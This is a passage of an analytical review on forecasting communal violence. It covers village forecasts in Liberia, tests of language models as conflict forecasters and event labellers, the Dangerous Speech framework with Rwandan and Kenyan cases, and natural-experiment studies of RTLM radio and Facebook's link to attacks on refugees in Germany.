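Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are generally much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start. Data on poverty or political institutions often change too slowly or arrive too late, so the only detailed, fast-changing input is usually past violence. Those data are also delayed. Croicu and von der Maase (2025) point out in *From newswire to nexus* that people compile conflict data by hand from news agency reports, and that even provisional figures arrive at least a few weeks after the events. A platform could use such forecasts to decide where it needs moderators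 who speak the local language, but not to decide which weekend to be on alert.

### A forecast for 242 Liberian communities

Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014), in *Predicting Local Violence*, forecast village-level violence in Liberia, where civil war had ended in 2003, and later checked the forecast against what happened. Two of the three also worked on the Colombia and Indonesia study. They surveyed residents and leaders in 242 towns and villages that county officials had nominated as unusually prone to disputes. They trained their models to predict violence in 2010 from 56 facts about each community in 2008, then forecast violence in 2012 before collecting any data on it.

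The study's best model identified up to 88% of the communities that went on to have violence, but it did so by flagging most communities, with about 4.5 false alarms for every correct one. In 2012, 40 of the 242 communities reported an incident, so the model must have flagged about 35 of those 40 and about 158 of the 202 peaceful ones.

| Community in 2012 | Violence | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
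| Flagged | 35 | 158 | 193 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 44 | 49 |
| Total | 40 | 202 | 242 |

About 18% of the flagged communities had violence, compared with 16.5% of the whole sample. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a flag at this threshold barely raised the odds of violence. The AUROC of 0.65 shows that the model had some skill, but it caught 88% of the violent communities mostly because it flagged four communities in five.

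The outcome was also much broader than communal violence, including murder, rape, armed fights and trials by ordeal, such as putting a hot machete on a suspect's skin. Only three communities reported a violent confrontation between tribes in 2012, far too few to test a forecast of communal violence.

Communities where minority ethnic groups had a place in local government had more violence, and this power-sharing was the strongest predictor. Blair and colleagues warn that it may not have caused the violence, since past conflict might have led to both.

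In 2010 the murder of a girl in one of the villages set off ethnic riots across the county. A survey might have shown the county was tense but could not have predicted the murder.

### Language models as forecasters and monitors

Language models can read news as it appears and may have learned a good deal about a country's politics in training, so they might succeed where forecasts based on slow-changing data fail. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level, given only the country's name and the dates.

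Nemkova also counted English-language news articles per violent event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. For the seven countries with the least coverage, including Myanmar, Somalia and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. For the four countries with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

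A simple regression that used eleven measures of recent violence, but not the country's name, did better than Llama or GPT-4o. Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which combines sensitivity and precision into a number from 0 to 1. The regression scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33, the same as always predicting escalation. When Nemkova added three months of event counts to the questions, Llama's score fell to 0.25 and GPT-4o's to 0.17. Nemkova thinks the models' forecasts reflected countries' reputations and not recent changes.

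Llama could not distinguish dangerous months from ordinary ones in the countries with the least text coverage. Its F1 was still higher there than in the most-covered countries, because escalations were more common and always predicting one scored well.

Language models have done better when given more text. Croicu and von der Maase trained models on news agency reports about pairs of fighting parties, such as a government and a rebel group. These models predicted rises and falls in the fighting better than models that used only conflict history. But the researchers tested only the 25 pairs with the most news coverage, and the groups behind a local riot may get no coverage.

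These tests also concern wars that are already under way. Deaths rose past the threshold in 20% of Nemkova's test cases. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses a similar task, in which a model gets 60 days of evidence on Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar or Ukraine and makes a two-week forecast. Escalations made up 21% of its cases. Both rates are about a hundred times the monthly risk of a first outbreak in a country with ten years of peace, so a model could do well on such tests and still be useless at forecasting first outbreaks.

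Language models might also speed up monitoring by sorting reports into types of event. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested four small open-weight models (versions of Mistral, OLMo, Llama and Gemma with 3 to 7 billion parameters) on descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. The models matched ACLED's labels for about 65% to 79% of the Nigerian events and 62% to 70% of the Cameroonian ones, and all four did worse on Cameroon.

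Gemma labelled 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never the reverse, so an analyst relying on it for atrocity warning would see more attacks on civilians than there were. Small wording changes that made one side sound illegitimate also reversed up to 34% of the labels for Nigeria and 67% for Cameroon, so the people who write the reports could influence the count.

Muki and Owolabi greatly improved two models by training them further on 81,104 African events from ACLED, and both reached at least 94% accuracy in each country. The models still treated government forces differently from other armed groups. The gains depended on thousands of labelled examples, which a place with no recent violence would not have.

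### Contests that AI systems nearly win

In general forecasting contests, the best AI systems are now about level with the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, compared with 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark.

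Nemkova's results are a poor basis for judging current systems because they come from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, which are two years old, and language models have improved greatly since. A 2026 model with access to local news might forecast conflict much better.

But contest questions are easier to forecast than local violence. A typical question from the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Someone had already chosen the question, there was plenty to read about it, and Tesla would publish the answer. With local violence, nobody knows which of thousands of towns to ask about. The relevant rumours may circulate only in a local language, and a small riot may never reach the news, in which case nobody can score the forecast correctly. As with mass killings, a bot could also score very well by giving every town almost no chance of a riot, which would not help anyone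 choose where to act.

### Whether social media data helps

Mueller and Rauh used newspapers and news services, and Croicu and von der Maase used news agency reports. Blattman and colleagues mention social media only as a source that future models might use.

*Predicting Collective Violence from Coordinated Hostile Information Campaigns in Social Media* (Mendieta, 2022), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested whether software could link a tweet to past or future violence. It used tweets in many languages from around the times and places of violent events between August 2013 and July 2014. Multilingual language models reached an AUROC of about 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best of the older methods. The signal before violence was stronger in tweets from closer to where the violence later happened.

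These results are encouraging but don't show that tweets improve a forecast. Mendieta's main comparisons are between different ways of classifying tweets, so they don't test whether any of these methods would beat a forecast based on past violence. The software may also have learned to recognise places where violence is common, from their languages or place names, rather than signs of a coming attack. And because the tweets came from around known violent events, the AUROC is little help in estimating how many false alarms the software would raise in an ordinary week.

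A convincing test would add social media data to a model that already used past violence and news, and check whether its forecasts of first outbreaks improved. Mueller and Rauh ran a test like this with political institutions, child mortality, conflicts in neighbouring countries and commodity prices, none of which reliably improved their model. Social media could do better because it changes by the hour. Schutte and colleagues linked hashtags to attacks in India the next day. Such hashtags are the kind of fast signal that these models lack, but they have yet to pass a similar test.

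## The dangerous speech framework as a warning system

Forecasters who want to use speech to predict conflict must first decide which speech to count. Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, has worked on that problem since the early 2000s, when she noticed that political leaders in very different countries had used similar language in the months and years before mass violence. Courts had begun to punish incitement to genocide without clearly defining the crime. At a symposium supported by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Benesch offered a framework for identifying incitement, intended for both courts and early-warning efforts.

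She later broadened the idea from a crime to a wider category that she called dangerous speech. In its practical guide, the Dangerous Speech Project defines this as any expression, including images, that makes its audience more likely to attack another group or to condone such attacks. Even in the largest massacres, only a small share of people, usually young men, do the killing. The definition includes condoning because many more people, such as the killers' relatives, friends and teachers, approve of the violence or encourage it.

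### Five questions about one speech

An analyst using the framework looks at the speaker, the audience, the message, the context and the medium. A speech that Léon Mugesera, a ruling-party politician, gave in Rwanda in November 1992 illustrates these factors. He told his Hutu listeners that armed men had shot a Hutu man, implying that the gunmen were Tutsi. He said of the enemy, "they only want to exterminate us: they have no other aim". The genocide of the Tutsi began 17 months later.

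A speaker's influence can come from office, charisma, religious standing or fame. Mugesera had the authority of the ruling party. Friends and relatives are influential too, which matters on WhatsApp. Someone who only passes a message on can also make it more dangerous. In 2017 a clip of a child's kidnapping spread through India on WhatsApp. It came from a Pakistani charity's film about child abduction, but somebody had cut the ending, in which the child comes home safely. Mobs killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018 as rumours of this kind spread.

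Audiences are more susceptible when they are already afraid, facing economic hardship or used to obeying authority. Analysts try to predict the effect on the listeners most likely to turn violent, not on the average listener. Mugesera's audience had some reason for fear, because a mainly Tutsi rebel army had invaded Rwanda two years earlier.

The message made an attack on Tutsi look like self-defence. Context in this framework includes past violence, discriminatory laws and competition for land or water. Rwanda had seen massacres of Tutsi from 1959 onwards, which made the message more dangerous.

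The medium's effect depends on its reach, how often it repeats a message, how much people trust it and what language it uses. Mugesera spoke in Kinyarwanda, the mother tongue of nearly everyone in Rwanda. Kenyans told Benesch that they heard messages in English or Swahili with their heads, and messages in their own languages with their hearts.

Mugesera's speech looks dangerous on all five counts. The only two the Project always requires are inflammatory content and a susceptible audience, so an anonymous rumour can qualify. The Project also treats danger as a matter of degree.

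Mugesera's speech is easy to recognize as dangerous now. Canada deported him, and a Rwandan court sentenced him to life in prison for the speech. An analyst in 1992 would have had to pick it out from many other inflammatory speeches, in Rwanda and elsewhere, that were not followed by genocide. Even an analyst who picked correctly would not have known whether the killing would start within weeks or 17 months later.

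### The hallmarks

The Project lists five recurring patterns, which it calls hallmarks.

- **Dehumanization** describes people as vermin, disease or demons. Rwandan extremists called Tutsi cockroaches, and the Khmer Rouge called their enemies microbes.
- **Accusation in a mirror** claims that the other group is about to attack, as Mugesera did. The name comes from an anonymous propaganda manual found in Rwanda after the genocide. It advised its readers to accuse their enemies of the very violence they were planning themselves.
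- **A threat to the group's purity or integrity** presents outsiders as contamination. In 2007–08 some Kalenjin in Kenya called Kikuyu people "madoadoa", or spots.
- **Claims of attacks on women and girls** invite men to act as protectors. The rape rumour that preceded the Mandalay riot is an example.
- **Questioning loyalty** targets members of the speaker's own group. A Rwandan newspaper declared in 1990 that Hutus who had Tutsi business partners or lovers were traitors.

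The Project has found at least one hallmark in every example of dangerous speech it has collected, but people who know the hallmarks are more likely to notice and collect speech that contains them, which weakens this evidence. The Project also accepts that a hallmark alone doesn't make a message dangerous. Nor is dehumanization necessary for cruelty. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom the guide cites, argues that people who humiliate their victims do so because they see them as human.

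### Why it isn't the same as hate speech

Hate speech vilifies people because of a group they belong to, whereas dangerous speech is defined by its likely effects. A warning that the neighbouring village plans an attack may start a killing without expressing any hatred, while a vile insult may leave its audience unmoved. The Dangerous Speech Project's *What is Dangerous Speech?* describes judging whether a message is dangerous as "an educated, systematic guess" about its effects. Because the category depends on effects, Benesch told the journalist Julia Angwin that nobody can make a list of dangerous words (Angwin (2023), in *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech*).

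Defining dangerous speech by its effects gives common ground to people who disagree about what counts as hateful, because they can usually agree that they don't want a massacre. But it makes it hard to test whether a single message is dangerous. If no violence follows, the speech may still have raised the risk, and if violence does follow, something else may have caused it. The Project says that outsiders generally cannot know whether speech caused an act of violence.

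The claim about early warning is easier to test because it concerns speech in aggregate. According to the Project, dangerous speech becoming more common or more extreme can be "an early warning indicator" of violence between groups. Benesch adds in *Dangerous speech* that speech affects people gradually and through repetition, which is a reason to watch trends instead of single posts.

The Project bases its claim on the historical pattern that divisive and frightening rhetoric rises steadily before mass violence. Studies of past massacres can only show how often rhetoric rises before violence, and a forecaster also needs to know how often it rises before peaceful elections. Suppose, using invented figures, that it rose before 90% of violent elections. If it also rose before 45% of peaceful ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and a rise would lift a 5% risk of violence to about 9.5%. If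 it rose before 85% of peaceful ones, a rise would barely change the estimate.

### The Kenyan election of 2013

Kenya's March 2013 election is the best-documented case of dangerous speech without mass violence. After the previous election, a disputed vote in December 2007, violence had killed more than 1,200 people and displaced over 600,000. Before the 2013 election, the technology organisations Ushahidi and iHub Research set up a monitoring project called Umati.

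iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) describes the method. Each monitor spent eight hours a day reading Facebook, Twitter, blogs, forums and online newspapers in English, Swahili, Somali, Sheng (a slang) and the languages of four large ethnic groups. For each statement they recorded who was speaking, whom it targeted, what it urged people to do and which hallmarks it contained. They also rated the speaker's influence and the content's inflammatory force from 1 to 3, and a formula turned the two ratings into one of three labels: offensive, moderately dangerous or extremely dangerous.

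Umati always gave a call to kill, beat or evict a 3 for content, but rated it only moderately dangerous if the speaker had little influence. It rated a barely inflammatory remark from a very influential speaker as extremely dangerous, so its ratings measured something quite different from how rude Kenyan social media was.

The rise in dangerous speech in Kenya met the Project's standard for a warning. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections* reports that extremely dangerous statements fell between November and January, then rose from 197 in February to 321 in March. Offensive statements rose from 122 to 405. Umati had started monitoring at weekends, but its total doubled in March even without the weekend statements, according to HumanIPO's *Kenya* (2013).

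*Too Little Action on Hate Speech?* counts 5,683 posts in the whole collection between October 2012 and May 2013, while iHub later gave a figure of over 7,000. Both sources say that about a quarter called for killing, beating or forced eviction, so there were at least 1,400 such calls. Yet the election was generally peaceful. iHub concluded that online hate speech alone is not a reliable precursor of violence, though it may reveal tensions that people also voice offline.

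Kenya may have been a case of successful prevention rather than a false alarm. Halakhe (2020), writing for the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, examines the reforms that Kenya's government made between 2008 and 2013, often with international help, as a reason the violence did not recur. Umati's staff also forwarded distress calls to a citizen reporting system that could alert the police. If these efforts worked, the speech may have been a sign of real danger. But if forecasters count every quiet election as successful prevention, a quiet election can never show that a warning was wrong.

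Umati's figures cannot settle the matter because nobody made a comparable count in 2007, so we cannot know whether 321 statements in a month was high or low for a Kenyan election. The timing is also a problem for a warning system. HumanIPO links the March peak to the vote count, the court case over the result and the Supreme Court's ruling, which means many of the posts were reactions to events everyone could already see.

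Monitoring only Twitter would also have made Kenya seem much calmer. About 90% of the statements Umati collected came from Facebook and only 3% from Twitter. Kenyan Twitter users publicly ridiculed people who posted hateful messages until those people retracted the messages or closed their accounts, a practice Umati's staff called "KOT cuffing", after "Kenyans on Twitter".

### Studies that try to predict violence

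Few studies compare speech before violence with speech in similar places or periods that stayed peaceful. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025), a review of prediction research, sorts 49 studies into five tasks, such as predicting whether a discussion will turn abusive or whether a banned user will reoffend. All five tasks concern what people will do online, even though the review's search terms included "hate crime".

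The Indian hashtag study by Schutte and colleagues comes closest to the right design because it includes days without violence. It also fits the framework unexpectedly well. The Project's guide describes language that is harmless in itself but can make other messages more dangerous by binding a group more tightly together. A devotional slogan that people also use as a battle cry could work this way.

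The signal would be a weak forecast, though. There were 99 incidents in roughly 5,300 state-days, a rate of about 1.9%. A hashtag signal that doubled the odds would raise the chance of an attack in a given state on a given day to only 3.7%. The researchers were testing whether hashtags affected attacks, so they did not set an alarm threshold or report how many false alarms it would produce. Evidence on hate crime is no stronger, since *Conspiracy to Commit* found only a few significant links between online conspiracy theories and offline offences.

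Another approach looks for psychological clues in language. In *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists*, Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2023) focus on identity fusion, in which a person's own identity merges with the group's. They argue that fused people become dangerous when they also see an existential threat from outsiders and approve of violence. Calling fellow members "brothers" or "family" is one sign of fusion.

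The researchers had earlier compared terrorists' manifestos with those of non-violent authors. They used the differences to build a Violence Risk Index, which weights twelve kinds of language. Four of them (fusion, dehumanization, justifications of violence, and calls for violence or announcements of it) make up 54% of the weight. Slurs, demonization and despair of peaceful solutions make up 25%, and five others, such as talk of martyrdom, make up the remaining 21%. The team searched six online groups for matching words and read samples to remove false matches.

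| Online group | Messages | Known link to violence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum | 1,164 | Users linked to several terror plots | 88 |
| Charlottesville 2.0, used by organisers of a 2017 far-right rally | 35,607 | Some members violent at the rally | 36 |
| Anticom, a white supremacist chat server | 188,302 | Some members violent at the rally | 28 |
| The Right Server, a far-right chat server | 678,246 | No known link to terrorism | 18 |
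| FootballForums.net | 304,910 | Perhaps a few hooligans | 4 |
| Third Hour, a Mormon forum | 161,977 | None known | 1 |

The order matches the groups' records, but the researchers knew those records when they chose the groups. The Charlottesville messages also include reactions to the rally, so not all of them were written beforehand. Iron March's score rests on a small sample, in which about 18 messages (1.55%) explicitly called for or announced violence.

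An intelligence agency needs to tell violent extremists from extremists who will never hurt anyone, which is harder than telling neo-Nazis from Mormons or football fans. But only one extremist group in the table had no known link to terrorism, and Ebner and colleagues ask whether some peaceful groups would score highly. They also had to remove many false matches by hand, because talk about real animals was mistaken for dehumanizing language and talk about family for identity fusion.

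Ebner and colleagues cite a study by Ryan Scrivens of users of the white supremacist forum Stormfront, in which non-violent users posted more about violent mobilisation than violent ones did. If that held elsewhere, a warning system that counted each user's violent posts would flag the wrong people. It might still work for whole communities, since people who talk about violence but never attack could encourage those who do.

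More recent work applies the same psychology to heads of state. For *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants* (British Academy, February 2026), Ebner and Whitehouse interviewed 20 experts on violent leaders and registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected "narcissists", who feel personally threatened, to target particular opponents, and "fanatics", who are fused with their group, to carry out mass violence. They expected leaders with both traits to be the deadliest.

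Ebner and Whitehouse tested their hypotheses on 700,000 words from twenty authoritarian leaders of the past 120 years, from Hitler and Stalin to Omar al-Bashir. The sample included a control group of leaders who could have used systematic violence but used little or none. Software searched for the relevant language, people checked the matches, and an AI system reviewed them again. They report statistically significant patterns that give initial support to their hypotheses.

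The control group improves on studying only tyrants. But the report gives no sensitivity or false alarm rate, and with twenty leaders and several traits, a significant difference between groups could still be a poor guide to any single leader. The team is expanding the sample to more than 120, including living leaders. The most convincing test would be to score living leaders now and check the scores against what happens over the next ten years. Even an accurate score would describe only the leader, so it would help little in forecasting riots that start without one.

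### When violence comes first

Events can increase both the amount and the severity of online hate. Lupu and colleagues measured a rise in racist posts after the killing of George Floyd. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (2018) examined more than 150 million Twitter and Reddit messages over 19 months, sorting them by target, attitude, severity and framing, and found that more messages directly advocated violence after extremist attacks.

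Both the volume and the severity of hate speech can jump after an attack, which is a problem for a monitor that tracks them. The jump may still be a sign of coming reprisals, and *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* describes a feedback loop between violence offline and hate online. To be useful, a speech monitor has to predict reprisals better than a much simpler rule that warns of them after every attack. Researchers could test this by comparing attacks of similar size that produced large and small surges in hate speech, and counting the reprisals after each.

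### What monitors miss

Earlier warnings rely on speech that is harder to identify. The Project's guide notes that speech just before violence is the clearest, because it often openly endorses violence. Months or years earlier, speakers tend to use coded language that they can later deny. In Kenya in 2008, radio broadcasts urged Kalenjin listeners to "clear the weeds", meaning Kikuyu people. Software that searched for the phrase would mostly find discussions of gardening. Umati's monitors had to record whether each statement used a proverb or code, which requires people who know what local phrases currently mean.

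Language also makes dangerous speech harder to detect. Umati found very few hateful statements written purely in ethnic languages, since most Kenyans posted in English, Swahili or slang. A classifier trained on textbook Swahili would struggle with that mixture. Work on datasets began late even for Bangla, which has more than 200 million speakers. *Mapping Violence* set out to build a dataset of sectarian posts in Bangla only in 2024. Smaller languages may have no labelled examples at all, and large companies haven't necessarily filled such gaps, as Facebook's gaps in Ethiopia show.

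Early classifiers performed poorly even with data built for the task. In *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020) reached a macro F1 of 59.6%, the average of the F1 scores for dangerous and other posts. They were looking for language such as physical threats, a narrower category than Benesch's that should be easier to recognise.

Fear speech, which tries to make people afraid of a religious or ethnic group, is harder to catch. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) studied it in thousands of public WhatsApp groups that discussed Indian politics. The messages tended to spread faster than others, and filters for toxic language could miss them because they contained little abuse. A calm, false account of a plot by Muslims would pass such a filter while matching the accusation-in-a-mirror hallmark. The paper argues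 that fear speech lowers the threshold for violence but that nobody can pinpoint it as the cause. The study covered only groups that outsiders could join, so it missed rumours in family chats and closed neighbourhood groups, where trusted friends forward them.

Large language models should be better at recognising what a post means when it contains no abusive words. *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech* (2024) cites work in which GPT-4 agreed well with human coders on violent speech. The paper's own classifiers, some of them built on language models, reached an F1 of only 0.69 on speech that provokes violence against Asian people, compared with 0.89 for hate speech. Today's models are much stronger and probably label explicit English threats well. There is less reason to trust them with a Kenyan proverb whose danger depends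 on an audience and a history that the post doesn't mention.

Small classification errors also distort trends. Suppose one post in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of dangerous posts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million posts, it flags 900 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. If the number of dangerous posts then doubles, total flags rise from 10,890 to 11,780, or about 8%. That increase would look like ordinary weekly variation, and a burst of harmless political posts before an election could easily produce a larger one.

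Even with perfect labels, researchers would need comparable counts from many elections, peaceful and violent, to interpret Kenya's 2013 figures. Such counts are becoming harder to make. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track public posts on Facebook. Ebner and colleagues could study extremist groups largely because activists had leaked the groups' messages, which platforms had since removed. Removing such posts may protect people, but unless platforms keep an archive that researchers can use, it also erases the record needed to measure how often similar speech is not followed by violence.

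## Natural experiments on media and violence

Counting dangerous posts can't show whether a medium adds to violence, because the same tensions can produce both the posts and the attacks. The cleanest test would give a radio station or a social network to some towns at random and withhold it from others. Nobody would run that test with media that call for killing, so economists look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determined who had access, such as a hill that blocked a radio signal or a server fault that took Facebook offline.

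A natural experiment on media and violence relies on an accident that changes what people hear or read and has no other connection to violence. Most disputes over these studies are about whether the accident meets both conditions.

### Hills and hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu hardliners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993 and quickly became Rwanda's most popular station. Once the genocide began in April 1994, its presenters urged listeners to kill Tutsis, called this self-defence, and made it clear that the new government would not punish anyone for taking part.

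Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive the radio station RTLM while the next, behind a hill, could not. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used radio engineers' software to predict the signal in each 90-metre square of the country, then calculated the share of each village that the station reached. The study measured violence by the number of people that local courts, called gacaca, later prosecuted for it in each village. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for attacks by ordinary civilians. The study covers 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

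The station's founders put one of its two transmitters in a Hutu political stronghold, so simply comparing villages with and without a signal would have been misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared villages within the same commune, a unit of about ten villages, and controlled for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. Villages with better reception did not differ from their neighbours on any other characteristic he could check.

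The basic regression was:

log(prosecutions) = β × coverage + controls + commune effect

Coverage is the share of a village's area with a signal, from 0 to 1. The estimate of β was about 0.5, which means that a village with full coverage had 62% to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. The national effect was much smaller because average coverage was 19% and only 104 villages had a signal across at least half their area. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of those prosecuted.

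The estimated share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for civilian violence. Most of the militia effect, about 16,000 of the 22,000 extra participants, came from spillovers between villages. Militia violence was higher in villages less than 10 km from places with good reception, even if their own reception was poor. Perpetrators told interviewers about gangs arriving from nearby hills to join the hunt, which fits this pattern.

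Measurement error can also create the appearance of spillovers. If the software misjudged a village's own signal, the signal next door might act as a second, better measure of it. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of a plausible size would produce a spillover coefficient of about 0.16 even without real spillovers, compared with the actual estimate of 2.04.

Another worry is that radio affected the trials rather than the killing, perhaps by encouraging witnesses to come forward. RTLM couldn't have done this because it stopped broadcasting in 1994. The state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, stayed on air, but its reception had no significant link with prosecutions. As a separate check, a household survey from 1999–2000 found that mothers in villages with RTLM reception had lost more of their children, but only if they had lived in the village during the genocide.

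### What the perpetrators said

Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, argues against the popular image of RTLM as a "radio machete" that drove the whole genocide. In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators in 15 Rwandan prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether radio had led them to take part, 85% said no. Nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. These denials are easier to believe because the perpetrators could have used radio as an excuse.

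Straus also found that the timing was wrong for radio to have been the main cause. Most of the killing happened in April, while the most extreme known broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. The evidence on timing is thin, because only four of the 34 broadcasts that the international tribunal transcribed definitely come from the first month.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott agree more than they seem to. The perpetrators who told Straus that radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence and to have led others. If the station moved a few organisers, who then went from house to house, their recruits could truthfully say that radio had not incited them. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews in support of the spillover result. Straus calls radio's effects "marginal and conditional", a fair description of a station that accounts for a tenth of participation.

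### Reception and listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that radio reception in a village does not show who was listening. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that men carried radios to the fields. In Rwanda, most farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Rwandans without a radio went to a neighbour's house to listen. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard.

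If Danning is right, many people in supposedly unexposed villages knew what RTLM was broadcasting. On its own, that would probably make Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate too low. Random error in a measure shrinks the estimated effect:

estimated effect = h × true effect

Here h is the share of the measure's variation that is real. Yanagizawa-Drott takes a value of 0.8 from an engineering test of the signal software, which would raise the coefficient from 0.5 to about 0.62. Poor information about who was listening would lower h further and so raise the implied true effect. Only systematic errors could create an effect where none existed. Danning suggests such errors could arise if families' choice between hillside and valley-bottom homes depended on the same terrain that the software used to predict the signal.

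Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to rank the rest, and repeated this on 100 random splits of the data. The scores below are a version of AUROC that compares villages by their number of prosecutions.

| Violence predicted | With radio reception | Without radio reception |
|---|---|---|
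| All violence | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Militia violence | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Civilian violence | 0.641 | 0.635 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. A map of RTLM's signal would have given a forecaster almost no help in predicting which villages would have the worst violence. But this is weak evidence that the station had no effect, because a real effect can be too small to help much with prediction. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage (about 23 percentage points) raised prosecutions by only 12% to 13%, and villages differed in many other ways.

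Danning wrote the article while working for FIRE, an American free speech group. In FIRE's summary for general readers, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, Danning accepts that the result does not prove RTLM had no effect.

A more serious challenge to the 10% figure came from *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), which used new data on RTLM's coverage and what it describes as more accurate measures of participation. It found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part, but violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. The paper suggests that the broadcasts helped to create a critical mass of people who started the killing in each place.

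Straus had found no match between RTLM's reach and early violence, but had to rely on four guesses at the station's range. Sources also disagree about the power of its transmitters. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, the one on Mount Muhe is ten times as powerful as the one in Kigali, the capital, but a radio technician told the tribunal that Mount Muhe's was the weaker. The 2024 result uses better coverage data, which is a good reason to prefer it. If it is right, RTLM made the genocide start sooner in some places, but its effect on the number of killers remains uncertain. For early warning, that would mean that places within range of the station had less time to react.

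The 10% estimate also assumes that nothing would have replaced the station. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, asked foreign governments to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and the State Department decided against it. If a foreign government had jammed RTLM, the Rwandan government might have moved the same presenters to Radio Rwanda.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

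Facebook users choose much of what they see and write a lot of it themselves, whereas RTLM's listeners all heard the same programme, so researchers need a different way to measure exposure to Facebook. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017, when around a million refugees had recently arrived. Two-thirds of the incidents were damage to refugee housing, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. They grouped the incidents by week in each of 4,466 municipalities.

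"Fanning the Flames of Hate" measured online hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party that let anyone post there and did not threaten to remove racist comments. The count ranged from 2 to 259 posts a week. The paper measured local exposure by the number of residents active on that page, about three per 10,000 people on average. In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose most in places where more residents used the page.

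But a town with many users of the AfD's Facebook page presumably has many AfD supporters, who might react to the same news without Facebook. Outages helped to separate the two explanations. Facebook had major outages across Germany in about nine of the 111 weeks. In those weeks, attacks no longer rose more in high-use towns when anti-refugee posting was heavier. Hundreds of local internet outages had the same result in the places they hit, although people elsewhere were still posting.

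Other checks supported the same conclusion. Posts on the page about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link also weakened during the 2016 European football championship, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, when other news drew attention away from refugees. In the version published in 2021, Müller and Schwarz add that right-wing posts were narrower in content and more loaded than news reports.

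### Half as many again, or a tenth of the total

The New York Times reported that attacks on refugees in Germany were about 50% more frequent where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Müller and Schwarz told the newspaper that the effect drove a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* that readers had focused on the 50% figure, which describes differences between towns, when the one-tenth figure was probably more relevant.

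Both figures can be true. In an invented example, 80 ordinary towns have one attack each and 20 high-use towns average one and a half. The high-use towns have 50% more attacks, but only 10 of the 110 attacks, or 9%, are due to Facebook. In Germany, a tenth of the incidents would be about 330 in just over two years.

Even the larger figure would be little help in predicting the next attack. An average week had about seven incidents per 1,000 municipalities. A 50% increase would raise that to about ten, so more than 98% of high-use municipalities would still go the week without an incident.

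Cowen mainly criticized the measure of Facebook use. Müller and Schwarz wanted a measure that did not depend on politics, so they counted local users of the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread that Germans of every class and region eat. Cowen pointed out that the page's 32 million likes came from around the world. The German data contained only 21,915 interactions, about five per municipality, so a small town's score must have depended heavily on chance. But such noise would normally hide a link rather than create one, and Müller and Schwarz found similar results with both measures.

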